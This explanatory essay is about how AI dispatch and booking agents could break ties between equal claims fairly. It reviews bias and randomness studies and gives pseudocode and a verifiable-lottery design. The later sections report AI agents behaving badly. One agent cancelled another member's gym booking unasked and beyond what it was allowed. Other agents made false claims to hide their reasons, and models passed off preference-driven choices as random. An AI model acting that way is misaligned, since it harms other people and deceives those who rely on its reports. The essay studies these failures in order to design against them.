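Longer lists make the problem worse. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 160 options, one of them correct. As the list grew, the models chose options nearer the top and had steadily more trouble finding a correct answer placed late. Once a model favoured an early wrong answer, a correct one further down was less and less likely to replace it. Text length was not the main cause, because adding up to 7,520 tokens (words or parts of words) of irrelevant material changed accuracy by between −8.5 and +2.5 points. Shuffling the options several times and combining the answers raised accuracy by about 20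 points at 160 options.

Suppose a flood produces 80 calls, and the agent reads them as one list and tends to favour those near the top. If the software sorts the calls by time, this tendency works like a first-noticed rule. If it sorts them by surname, the tendency favours people whose names come early in the alphabet. Older software seldom has this problem. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) points out that conventional recommendation models usually give the same result whatever the order of the input.

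### Fifteen candidates for one kidney

In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested three models on real records from the American transplant network. For each of 20 donated kidneys, they asked each model to choose the best of 15 candidates, all compatible in blood type, height and weight. They shuffled the list three times and ran each order five times, for 300 choices per model. One version of the records included blood type, height and weight, and the other left them out.

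A draw that gave each of the 15 candidates an equal chance would, on average, choose each group as many times as it has candidates in the table. In each pair of figures, the first is the models' choices without the three medical facts and the second is their choices with them.

| Group | Average under an even draw | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 96 | 109, 93 | 107, 105 | 79, 98 |
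| White | 123 | 49, 121 | 54, 120 | 142, 81 |
| Black | 90 | 108, 114 | 115, 95 | 76, 83 |
| Hispanic | 60 | 101, 44 | 106, 59 | 62, 94 |
| Asian | 25 | 42, 21 | 25, 22 | 18, 42 |

Claude chose White candidates 49 times without the medical facts and 121 times with them. This doesn't prove that it preferred other groups, because compatible candidates don't necessarily have equal claims. They also differed in age, waiting time and home state, which may have varied with ethnicity. The sample is also small. If a model always picked the same person for a given kidney, there would effectively be only 20 choices, and the share going to White candidates under an even draw would have a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points. Claude's shortfall of 25 points is large even by that standard, but Gemini's excess of 6 points is not.

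The more useful result for designers is how much the totals changed when the researchers added facts on which every candidate was already acceptable. Murray and colleagues conclude that all three models ranked women and Asian candidates higher without those facts, but in their own averages Gemini ranked both groups lower without them.

For one kidney the researchers examined closely, the two highest-ranked candidates lived in states near the donor. Models often mentioned distance or waiting time when explaining their rankings, though nobody had told them to favour either. An agent without instructions may therefore follow something like the proximity rule, even for people whose estimates already account for the journey.

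### Equal candidates from different groups

Hiring audits come closer to a true tie, because researchers can give a model the same qualifications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and had disappeared by 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, whereas models from 2024 onwards favoured women or neither sex.

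Direct comparison can magnify the effect of gaps as small as a point or two. If an agent scores both applicants and picks the one with the higher score, a bias of a hundredth of a point is enough to decide every otherwise exact tie in the same direction.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also found that models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. These effects were weak in models trained only to predict text, and stronger after alignment, the later training meant to make a model behave as people want. So designers can't assume that a model trained to be fair will treat equal claims equally. The penalty for disability is especially worrying in an emergency service, since callers who have trouble speaking or hearing may already take longer to get through.

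Other results are more encouraging. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found no significant differences by race or gender in the hiring rates of the models it tested. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) found none in the scores or rankings that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol gave to CVs, though it cautions that this doesn't show an absence of bias. Rerunning these models changed their shortlists about as much as changing an applicant's group did, or more. This instability can hide a bias. Nobody knows what chances it gives each person, though it can look like a lottery.

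A system called Laya in the same study had the reverse problem. It gave identical answers every time it saw the same CVs, so repeating a case word for word would not have revealed any inconsistency. But small edits to the CVs removed between 12% and 24% of the people on its shortlist, including people whose edits did not change their group.

The evidence doesn't support a general prediction about which group a model will favour. Someone who audited an OpenAI model in 2023 and corrected for its preference would have been correcting in the wrong direction a year later. A written rule can stay the same when the model changes, but the designers still have to check that the new model follows it.

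### From an answer to an action

In nearly all of these experiments, a model read a short, tidy description and named its choice. A dispatch agent works from transcripts, maps and half-finished calls, and it sends a vehicle to the person it chooses. Hosseini and colleagues cite other research in which models' stated values differed from the choices they made in more detailed scenarios. The choices in these experiments could similarly differ from what an agent does with a real ambulance, and none of the kidney studies tested for this difference.

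A model's choice also depends on the options it is given. The models that left the kidney to chance could do so because the researchers had offered that as an answer. An agent whose only actions are "send to Ana" and "send to Ben" can't do the same, even if its model would judge a draw to be fair. If the agent writes "decide randomly", another part of the system still has to make the draw. Otherwise the model will pick a name itself, and models are poor at choosing randomly.

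## Writing the rule into an agent

Designers can write a rule instead of relying on a model's default choices. Besides choosing a tie-breaker, they must decide who is eligible, how close two claims must be to count as tied, and what the agent should do if the draw fails.

### What the model's developer leaves open

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, sets out a chain of command for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction has an authority level and that the model should follow the instruction with the higher level. This rule settles a conflict between the ambulance service and a caller, but not one between two callers on the same level.

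In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith distinguish Claude's *principals*, whose instructions it should give weight to, from other people whose interests it should consider. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build services on its models, and users. Ana and Ben need the same ambulance but aren't giving the agent conflicting orders, so it can't decide who should get the ambulance by knowing whose instructions take priority, and the operator has to supply a rule for choosing between them.

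Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They think clear rules make most sense when errors would do serious harm, when individual judgement may be unreliable, or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. All three conditions apply to deciding who gets the last ambulance. OpenAI expects its models to fill in missing details during agentic tasks, so an agent without a tie-breaking rule may well choose a caller without asking anyone.

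Designers could instead match the agent to a person they trust. The US defence research agency DARPA announced a programme called In the Moment for decisions that often have no single right answer, including medical triage (DARPA, 2022). The programme aims to score how closely an algorithm matches the attributes of trusted humans, and to test whether a closer match makes people more willing to delegate decisions to it (Turek, 2024, *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*).

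For this programme, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios about six attributes. A high level of "continuing care" means staying with the current patient, and a high level of "utilitarianism" means trying to save the most people. "Fairness" means valuing nobody more for their identity or past actions, and "moral desert" means favouring patients who have behaved well. Without instructions, Llama 2 13B's answers matched a target level of an attribute about half the time. When the researchers described the target in the prompt and combined ten answers per scenario, the answers matched 83% of the time for high levels and 86% for low levels. In a demonstration from *ALIGN* (2025), a small model initially chose to treat a thief, who had the more serious injuries. After the researchers told it to value moral desert, it chose the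 person who had tried to stop the thief.

Matching may suit a commander who wants an agent to decide as he would, but it is a poor basis for a public ambulance service, because Ana's chances shouldn't depend on which dispatcher the designers chose to imitate. The programme also measures whether the person who delegates trusts the agent, not whether the patients do. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) says DARPA wants people to delegate 85% of decisions in the second phase, which covers cybersecurity, up from 60% in the first.

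One part of Kitware's design is useful for ties, however. Its language models only score the options, and a separate statistical model makes the recommendation. A dispatch agent can divide the work similarly. A model estimates survival, then ordinary code compares the estimates and draws lots if they are tied.

### Who is in the running, and on what facts

The rule first has to define a claimant. If only callers count, Cara has no claim until she phones. It is better to count everyone a caller reports as needing the ambulance, because some people can't phone. The agent must then merge reports about the same person, or Ben would get extra chances whenever several neighbours rang about him.

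The agent also has to close the list at some point. Waiting a fixed time gives slow callers a chance, but if each minute of delay lowers the probability of survival by 0.02, a one-minute wait lowers it by as much as the whole gap between Ana and Ben. The agent can avoid this delay by keeping the list open only until the ambulance leaves and updating the draw as people call.

Designers can list either the facts the agent may use or the facts it may not. A list of forbidden facts leaves the agent free to use anything the designers forgot, such as membership of a debate club. A list of permitted facts is safer, although a person will have to deal with relevant facts that nobody foresaw. The dispatch agent needs only the address and each person's estimated survival, including the effect of the drive. The code that compares claims never needs to receive names, ages or occupations.

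German rules for self-driving cars contain a similar restriction. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) said in its report to the transport minister that when an accident is unavoidable, software must not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Germany's Road Traffic Act (April 2024 text, published by juris) prohibits a car's accident-avoidance system from weighting lives by personal characteristics when the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another.

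These rules apply to vehicles, and designers can't copy them word for word into a dispatch system. A patient's chance of survival depends partly on age and physical constitution, so a complete ban on using them would rule out survival estimates. A dispatch rule can let the agent use age to estimate survival but forbid it to use age again when comparing callers or choosing between them.

### The margin, the numbers and the draw

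Designers can set the tie margin at zero, derive it from the uncertainty of the estimates, or fix it as a number of lives. A fixed number is the easiest to explain and check. The rule below uses 0.04, measured from the highest score.

The rule should also specify whether a gap of exactly 0.04 is a tie, and the software has to apply this consistently. In the usual binary format, a computer calculates 0.62 − 0.58 as slightly more than 0.04 and 0.60 − 0.56 as slightly less, so it could treat only one of these pairs as a tie. Storing the estimates as whole percentage points solves this.

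Designers next decide whether group size counts. They can add up everybody's chances, as the greater-number rule requires, or compare only the strongest individual claim at each address. They could also weight the draw by group size, which gives Ana a chance but saves fewer people on average.

The German commission considered a similar problem. It prohibited "offsetting" victims against one another, but said general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It reasoned that if the programming lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest before anybody knows who the victims will be. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, a commission member who was asked about a court ruling against shooting down hijacked planes similarly says that the passengers on such a plane can be identified, whereas a car's programmers don't know whom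 an accident will involve.

The commission separately considered cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible. It seemed reasonable to the commission to choose the option in which the fewest people would die, but its members could not agree and called for further study. Ana, Ben and Cara are in this position, since the ambulance endangers none of them and the worst it can do is fail to reach someone. The Road Traffic Act doesn't settle the question either, because its clause on choosing between lives does not mention numbers.

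The rule below breaks ties with an equal-chance lottery between addresses, since call time and distance may keep favouring the same people. Weighting the lottery by the number of people at each address would be a mistake if the scores already add up everyone's chances. Suppose Ana has a 0.60 chance and two people at another address have 0.31 each. Their total of 0.62 is within the margin and already reflects that there are two of them, so giving them two tickets to Ana's one would count their number twice.

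### Failures, human decisions and explanations

The agent needs a fallback in case the random-number service doesn't respond. The time each call reached the switchboard is a reasonable one. A list of residents shuffled in advance is worse, because anyone who had seen it would know who was going to win. The agent should log every use of the fallback, because an operator who can make the draw fail could do so whenever the fallback would favor a particular caller.

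Asking a person to settle the tie also takes time. At 0.02 expected lives per minute, a 30-second delay loses 0.01. A person who always recognised Ana's slightly stronger claim could gain only that much over a coin toss, so even a perfect judge would bring no net benefit. People are more useful when an estimate is missing or a caller mentions something the permitted facts don't cover, such as wanting another patient to go first. They should act before the draw, because someone who can cancel a result after seeing it can keep drawing until they get the one they want.

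The German commission's deeper objection is that choices between one human life and another depend on the actual situation and cannot be "clearly standardized", so programmers cannot write a rule for them that is ethically unquestionable. This objection is strong against a detailed crash rule for cars, because much depends on how people behave in the last second. It is weaker for dispatch, because the facts fit into a short file and the agent has to act on them one way or another.

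Under the Road Traffic Act, a self-driving car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a minimal-risk state, and it can propose a manoeuvre for a human supervisor to approve. A dispatch agent has no equivalent safe state, because an ambulance that stays parked saves neither caller. If the agent asks a person for help, the rule therefore needs a time limit and a default for when nobody answers.

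The last decision is what to tell the callers. Ana needs to know at once whether a crew is coming and what to do in the meantime, but an explanation of the draw can wait. Later, she or her family should be able to see the rule, the scores and the record of the draw, but not Ben's medical details. The agent shouldn't promise anyone a crew before the ambulance leaves, because a promise would give that caller a new claim. It also shouldn't invent a reason to soften the news. Askell and Carlsmith allow Claude to withhold information but want it to "basically never directly lie".

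The Road Traffic Act is again a partial model. It requires keepers of autonomous cars to store data on conflict situations, including accidents and near-accidents, and lets third parties demand the data they need to pursue certain legal claims.

### The rule for the dispatch agent

The following pseudocode combines these decisions. It applies until the ambulance leaves. Diverting a crew already on the road needs a separate rule.

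```
SETTINGS
  MARGIN = 4 percentage points
  score(address) = the sum of all claimants' chances of survival
                   if the ambulance goes to that address

WHEN THE AMBULANCE BECOMES FREE
1. List everyone whom a caller reports as needing it, once each.
2. Calculate each address's score in whole percentage points.
   If an estimate is missing, ask the duty officer.
   If no answer comes within 15 seconds, use the average
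   for calls of that kind.
3. best = the highest score
   tied = all addresses with score >= best - MARGIN
4. If tied contains one address, choose it.
   Otherwise, draw one address from tied with equal chances.
   If the draw fails, choose the address in tied whose first
   call reached the switchboard earliest.
5. If a new report arrives before the ambulance leaves,
   repeat steps 1 to 3.
   - If the chosen address is no longer in tied, repeat step 4.
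   - Otherwise, if a new address has joined tied, switch to it
     with probability 1 / (number of addresses in tied).
6. Send the ambulance. Tell each caller whether it is coming.
   Store the estimates, the tied addresses and the draw.
```

Ana's address scores 60 and Ben's scores 58. Any address with at least 56 points counts as tied, so both go into the draw and each has a 1/2 chance. If the draw selects Ben, the ambulance goes to him, and the agent tells Ana that no crew is available.

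When Cara is with Ben, their address scores 58 + 58 = 116 and Ana's scores 60. An address now needs 112 points to be tied, so the agent sends the ambulance to the pair without a draw. Designers who don't think the number of people should count can instead define the score as the highest individual chance at the address. The scores are then 60 and 58 again, and Ana has a 1/2 chance.

Step 5 matters if the agent learns of Cara's need late. Suppose it has already drawn Ana's address, but the ambulance is still at the station. The new report raises the other address to 116, which breaks the tie, so the agent sends the ambulance to the pair.

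A new caller can also change the result for someone whose own situation stays the same. If a caller at a third address scores 63, the minimum for a tie rises to 59, so Ana stays in and Ben drops out, even if he won the first draw. If Ben did win it, the agent draws again between Ana and the newcomer. If Ana won it, the newcomer replaces her with probability 1/2. Either way, Ana and the newcomer each have a 1/2 chance. Ben may feel cheated, but keeping him in could send the ambulance to someone whose claim is weaker than the newcomer's by more than the margin.

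### A cancelled appointment

The same decisions arise when a patient cancels a routine clinic appointment for Thursday at ten and two people on the waiting list, Dina and Emil, want it. With two days to spare, the clinic's booking agent can ask who is free and accept replies until noon. Giving the slot to whoever replies first would favour people who can check their phones at work.

| Decision | Dispatch agent | Booking agent |
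|---|---|---|
| Who is a claimant | Everyone whom a caller reports as needing the ambulance | Patients on the list who say they can come |
| When the list closes | When the ambulance leaves | At noon |
| Permitted facts | Estimated survival, address | Urgency group, date of request, earlier ties lost |
| What counts as a tie | Scores within 4 points of the highest | The same urgency group |
| Does group size count? | Yes | No, since the slot is for one person |
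| Tie-breaker | Equal-chance lottery | Earlier request, then more ties lost since the last win, then an equal-chance lottery |
| If the procedure fails | Earliest call to reach the switchboard | Try again later that day |
| When a person decides | An estimate is missing | A patient disputes their urgency group |
| What people learn | Whether a crew is coming, with an explanation later | The result and the reason |

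Suppose both patients are in the routine group. If Dina asked for an appointment on 3 March and Emil on 10 March, the agent gives her the slot without a draw. Order of request makes sense here, unlike for the ambulance, because more slots will come up. If both asked on 3 March and neither has lost a tie before, the agent draws lots. If Emil wins, Dina keeps her place on the list, and the agent records that she has lost one tie.

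Asking about availability first also avoids a problem from Pittsburgh's antibody lottery, in which most of the winners never received the drug.

### When the same people tie again

Dina and Emil might tie repeatedly if both were waiting for a series of physiotherapy sessions. A fresh draw each time gives them equal chances, but over ten ties there is about an 11% chance that one will win at least eight. Under the booking rule, the first draw decides who goes first and they then take turns, so neither is ever more than one session ahead. With three people who always tie, the rule produces a rotation.

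Whether past losses should count depends on what people receive from a draw. Lazenby regards a chance of winning as something a person has received even if they lose. On that view, Dina and Emil are even after the first draw, and the next tie should be settled by another draw. If only sessions matter, Emil is one ahead and Dina should go next. The second view seems more natural for physiotherapy, because a person who loses the draw gets no treatment for their bad knee.

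One practical drawback of taking turns is that Dina knows she will win the next tie, so she could turn down an inconvenient slot and wait for a better one. The clinic can discourage this by counting a refusal as a win, although that would be unfair to someone who had a good reason to refuse.

Past losses should probably not affect who gets the ambulance. If Ben lost a draw last year and survived because another crew became free, that doesn't make his need now greater than Ana's. Giving priority for past losses would also favour people who call often over first-time callers.

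### Many copies of the same agent

A fixed tie-breaker does more harm when many organisations use it. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman warn that although one arbitrary automated rejection may be tolerable, copies of the same system can reject the same person everywhere.

Suppose three clinics use the same booking agent and each has one free slot. Dina and Emil are tied at all three, and each needs only one appointment. The table shows how likely it is that both will be seen.

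| How the copies break ties | Chance that both patients get an appointment |
|---|---|
| Alphabetical order | 0 |
| A draw, with the same random value at every clinic | 0 |
| A separate draw at each clinic | 3/4 |
| A shared list that removes a patient once they have a slot | 1 |

Alphabetical order gives Dina all three slots. Using the same random value for all three clinics' draws is a less obvious fault, because each draw gives each patient a 1/2 chance. But the draws always have the same result, so one patient gets every slot and the other gets none. With separate draws, that happens only a quarter of the time.

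Separate draws are therefore better than a fixed rule, but coordination is better still when the clinics can arrange it. A random tie-breaker also doesn't correct errors that every copy makes earlier. If the clinics all use the same model and it puts Emil in the wrong urgency group, he will never be tied with Dina.

### Agents that represent one side

So far the agent has been neutral, but a personal agent acts for one person and may be competing with other people's agents for the same thing. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation through an unsecured connection. He hadn't asked it to do this, and it couldn't undo the cancellation.

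Taraz and colleagues then built an experiment in which personal agents had to divide work between employees of an invented company. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had to take different tasks, one of which meant working with Bob. Private messages showed that both wanted to avoid him because of harassment. Each personal agent could read its own employee's messages but was told to keep them confidential, while the agent chairing the discussion pressed everyone for reasons. In the main experiment with seven open-weight models, only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks fully staffed.

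A coin flip would have broken the deadlock. In 80 runs with the strictest confidentiality instructions, agents mentioned flipping a coin or drawing lots in 11 and flipped a coin in two. In one of those two runs, Carol's agent lost the flip but kept its claim to the other task, so the work remained unstaffed. In the second, it had promised to accept the result and did.

More often, an agent refused the flip and concealed the reason. One said the flip would be "a do-over of a closed call", but its private reasoning was that Carol would have a 50% chance of ending up with Bob. In a run without confidentiality instructions, an agent facing a possible flip revealed that a colleague was the obstacle, because it judged this less harmful than the flip.

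Taraz and colleagues present these runs as individual examples and draw no quantitative conclusions from them. The refusals also don't show that personal agents reject fair draws in general, because a coin flip is a bad way to decide which woman must work with a man who harassed her. A manager should have changed the assignment. In a smaller test with two models, Alice's agent gave way more often when her reason for avoiding Bob was trivial or prejudiced. She ended up working with him in six of eight runs when she only disliked his mannerisms, compared with none of eight when he had harassed her.

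The experiment does show why a neutral agent shouldn't rely on what a personal agent tells it. Of the 135 open-weight agents in the main experiment that tried to avoid Bob, 107 made false claims or passed off a true consideration as their real reason. In a further comparison, adding an instruction never to lie barely changed the number of false claims. Ben's personal agent may exaggerate his symptoms if it phones for an ambulance, so the dispatch agent should check its account as it would any other caller's.

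Ben's agent can still argue that he has a strong claim and supply evidence for it, but it should not be able to run the draw, change the list of claimants or reject the result. In the booking example, the clinic's system should assign the slot itself as soon as the draw ends, so that a losing agent cannot keep it. Some agents may have a good objection to drawing lots at all, as Alice's did, and they need a person they can tell in confidence before the draw.

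## Making a draw that others can check

The dispatch rule requires the agent to draw one address with equal chances, but it doesn't specify how to make the draw. Language models asked to pick at random choose some options more often than others, and a single answer wouldn't reveal this bias. Callers also can't tell whether an operator kept asking the model until it named the person the operator wanted.

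### Models make poor coins

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models to imitate a fair coin toss. They asked 50 times in each of four languages and told the models to answer without reasoning first. In 50 tosses, a fair coin lands heads between 18 and 32 times about 97% of the time.

GPT 5.1 answered heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese, and in Spanish it gave the same answer 98% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split evenly in Spanish but named the same side in every Chinese trial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always answered tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, and mostly heads in French. If heads meant that Ana got the ambulance, her chance of getting it would depend on the prompt's language.

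When Zheng and colleagues replaced the letters A to D with shapes, Greek letters or random tags, the models still chose some labels more often than others, and this bias was often stronger than with the letters.

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) let models reason, but found that longer reasoning did not reliably make their draws more accurate. They asked four models for a 0 or a 1, with the probability of a 1 set at each of 101 values between 0 and 1. Llama 3.1 70B missed the target by an average of 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and by 12 points when it gave both probabilities. The best wording differed from model to model.

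For agents that cannot call a random-number tool, Xiao and colleagues propose *verbalized rejection sampling*. A program flips a fair coin to propose a person, and repeats this until the model accepts the proposal. To give Ana a 60% chance and Ben 40%, the model should accept Ana every time she is proposed and Ben two-thirds of the time. Out of six proposals, it would then accept three for Ana and two for Ben on average. This method cut Llama's average error from 20 points to 6.

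This method doesn't help with an equal-chance lottery, though. With a target of 50%, the model should accept every proposal from the program's coin, so its involvement can only make the draw less fair. Xiao and colleagues reply that they are studying how well models handle chance in words, and that some agents have no tools or may not use them. That is a reasonable research aim, but a dispatch service that can supply the coin should use it directly.

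### A random choice that followed the model's preferences

Giving the model a source of random numbers doesn't solve the problem if the model also decides what the numbers mean. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, showed this with 100 things that a group of friends might do on a weekend in Los Angeles, from hiking in a state park to hunting. They first asked each model to rate every activity from 0 to 100, four times with each of five wordings. In new conversations, they showed the model two activities and asked it to pick one completely at random, because the friends couldn't agree. Each activity came up about 200 times across 10,000 pairings.

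The models did this under three conditions: without tools, with a clock that gave the time to a millionth of a second, and with a tool that flipped a fair coin. For each condition, Betley and colleagues calculated the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it. A correlation of 0 means the ratings did not predict the picks, and 1 means they predicted them perfectly along a straight line. With 100 activities, chance alone can easily produce correlations between about -0.2 and 0.2.

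| Model and reasoning setting | No tools | Clock | Coin-flip tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

GPT-5.5 checked the clock whenever it had one, but its picks still followed its ratings because it often decided what the reading meant after seeing it. "An even number means the first option" and "an even number means the second option" are equally natural rules, so anyone who chooses between them after seeing the number also chooses the winner. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy 73 and a nightclub table 20.5. It used one rule when that rule selected the mountain, and a different rule when the first would have selected the nightclub. Occasionally a model stated a rule in advance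 and then changed it without saying so.

The coin gave less opportunity for this, probably because people commonly let heads stand for the first option. GPT-5.5's remaining correlation of 0.14 is small enough to be due to chance.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning setting, and bias generally fell as models reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning may therefore fix the problem, but a caller's life would then depend on a setting that somebody might lower to save time or money.

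The models' own accounts would not have revealed the problem, because the models rarely admitted to a preference. Some wrote in their reasoning that they would choose the option they liked, then told the user that the choice was random. Betley and colleagues consider whether the ratings reflected what was good for the friends rather than what the model liked. Liking usually predicted the picks better, but the two were too closely related to rule out the other explanation. Either motive would deprive Ben of an even chance. The experiment did not involve choices between people, so it cannot show which callers a model would favour.

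### What shuffling the list can fix

Because models may favour a place in a list, designers often shuffle the options first. Let *a* be the chance that the model picks Ana when she is listed first, and *b* the chance when she is second. After a fair shuffle, her overall chance is

(a + b) / 2.

If the model picks Ana with probability a when she is listed first and b when she is listed second, her chance after a fair shuffle is the average of a and b. A model that picks whoever is first 90% of the time has a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so her chance is exactly 1/2. If the model also responds to something in her file, such as her job, a might be 0.95 and b 0.65, which makes her chance 0.80. Shuffling removes the advantage of being listed first, but not the advantage her file gives her.

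If the options aren't shuffled, it can be impossible to tell whether a model chose one for its features or its position. Zheng and colleagues showed models a row of four roses that were identical except for a barely visible blur on the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6's "random" choice was the third rose in 44 of 50 English trials and in all 50 Chinese ones. The blur may have influenced its choice, but so may the rose's position.

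Designers could also remove the details by showing the model only the labels 1 and 2, after a program has secretly assigned them at random. Ana then has a 1/2 chance however biased the model is. But the random assignment is what makes the draw fair, so the program could pick the winner itself. Shuffling is more useful earlier, when the model estimates survival from several calls and their order might distort its estimates.

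### Six steps for a draw

Ordinary code can make a fair draw, but others can't necessarily check that it was fair. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that an operator can rerun a program until it gives the result they want, trying thousands or millions of results in minutes. Each result looks legitimate because a fair draw could have produced it. Publishing the program doesn't help if it uses fresh random numbers each time, because nobody can reproduce the run.

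They therefore recommend computing every random choice from a *seed*, a recorded random value that always leads to the same result. The operator must not be able to control the seed, predict it or replace it. A *commitment* fixes the rest. It works like a sealed envelope: the operator publishes a short value computed from a document, and can later reveal the document but can't substitute another. For the ambulance, the procedure has six steps:

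1. *Freeze the list.* The code saves the tied addresses and their scores, so that nobody can add or remove one after seeing the result.
2. *Fix which result means which address.* The code numbers the addresses from 0 in the order their first calls reached the switchboard. The winner will be the remainder when the draw's number is divided by the number of addresses.
3. *Publish a commitment.* The code sends a commitment to the list and the numbering to a log outside the service, which records the time.
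4. *Take a seed created afterwards.* Since the seed didn't exist when the list was frozen, nobody could have arranged the list to suit it.
5. *Compute the winner.* The code turns the seed into a large number and takes the remainder.
6. *Record everything.* The service keeps the list, the seed, the result and whatever else an inspector needs to repeat the calculation.

Ben's call came 20 seconds before Ana's, so the frozen list for the first draw of incident 4127 reads "0 = Ben, score 58; 1 = Ana, score 60". The code adds a long random *opening key* to the list and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character is different. Without the opening key, an outsider could guess likely lists and check which one matched the published fingerprint.

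The fingerprint goes into the log before the seed arrives. The code then hashes the seed together with the incident and draw numbers, and gets a very large number that ends in 7. The number is odd, so dividing it by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, and the ambulance goes to Ana.

If Ben's family complains, an inspector can open the commitment, look up the seed and repeat the calculation. If the operator had switched the two numbers after seeing the seed, the list would no longer match its fingerprint. *Accountable Algorithms* notes that an operator can still refuse to open a commitment or claim to have lost the key. The inspector then can't tell what the commitment contained, but will know that something is wrong and can presume that the operator cheated.

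Courts could use hash commitments too. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) proposes a tool based on these commitments, which computers can run quickly.

The number in step 5 has to be large. If it were a single digit and three addresses were tied, the digits 0, 3, 6 and 9 would select the first address, giving it a 40% chance. With a number hundreds of digits long, the difference between the addresses' chances is negligible.

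When a new caller changes the tied list, the agent needs a new commitment and a new draw number, and the record should include the call that caused the change. If the software only crashes and restarts, it must reuse the old list and seed. Method of Equal Shares' *How to break ties?* gives a similar rule for a voting method that cities can use to choose public projects. Officials usually run the calculation several times with different starting budgets, and the guide advises them to draw one random order and use it for every run.

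### Where the seed comes from

A *randomness beacon* is a public service that publishes new random values on a schedule. Kroll and colleagues describe one run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a value every few minutes. The booking agent could use the first value published after its list closes at noon, and Dina and Emil could look it up themselves.

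This is too slow for an ambulance. If values came every two minutes, the agent would wait one minute on average. At the rate used above, that wait would reduce the expected number of lives saved by about 0.02.

A *verifiable random function* can produce a draw at once. Someone creates a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The secret key turns any input, such as "incident 4127, draw 1", into exactly one output, which looks random to anyone without that key. It also produces a short proof that anyone with the public key can use to confirm that the output is correct. Running the function again on the same input gives the same output, so the key holder can't keep trying for a better one.

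However, the key holder can work out the answers in advance. If the ambulance service held the key, a dishonest operator could work out the answers for the next few incident numbers and assign a favoured caller to a suitable one. A separate body, such as a health inspectorate, should therefore hold the key and answer only after it has received the commitment. The operator must also be unable to vary the input freely. If the input included the fingerprint, an operator who knew the secret key could try different opening keys until the preferred caller won.

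| Party | What it could still do |
|---|---|
| Ambulance service | Invent a caller, misstate an estimate, or publish several commitments for one draw and open the one that suits it |
| Beacon operator | Choose a value, or tell somebody what it will be before publishing it |
| Holder of the secret key | Work out results early and leak them, or refuse to answer |
| Callers | Exaggerate symptoms, or report an emergency that doesn't exist |
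| Language model | Favour someone in the estimates, before the draw begins |

If the outside log accepts only one commitment for each draw number, the service can't submit several and choose among them. It is harder to deal with a key holder who refuses to answer, because that triggers the fallback, which favours the earliest caller. The key holder should therefore receive only the commitment, which hides who called first.

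Insiders have exploited the source of randomness before. An employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that made its draws and used information from that software to buy winning tickets. Some people also distrust NIST's beacon because NIST once approved a random-number method in which the National Security Agency had very probably hidden a weakness.

Combining several sources protects against one dishonest source. If the inspectorate and a patients' group each supply a number and the code adds them, the remainder after division by 2 is fair as long as either number is random and neither party knows the other's when it chooses. Both must therefore commit to their numbers before revealing them. Whoever reveals second can still work out the result first and refuse to reveal, so the rules must cover refusals.

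### The visa lottery of 2011

The United States grants about 50,000 residence visas a year through a lottery. For the 2012 lottery, the government promised everyone in a given region the same chance, whatever day they applied, and received almost 15 million applications. According to the D.C. Circuit (2012), a federal appeals court, the government posted the results on 1 May 2011 and blocked access to them four days later, after people complained that nearly all the winners had applied on the first two days. By then, about 22,000 winners had seen their results.

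More than 90% of the winners had applied on those two days. CBS News reported that applications had been open for 30 days, so if they had arrived evenly, a random draw would have taken about 7% of winners from those two days. The State Department's *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) attributed the problem to a computer error, cancelled the results and announced a new draw from the original entries.

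Kroll and colleagues use this lottery to show how an agency could prove that a draw followed its rule. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw. Publishing every application would have revealed who had applied, and some applicants had reason to fear that. People in their home countries might take a win as proof that the winner had secretly worked for the United States. A winner who could show that the selection was random would be safer.

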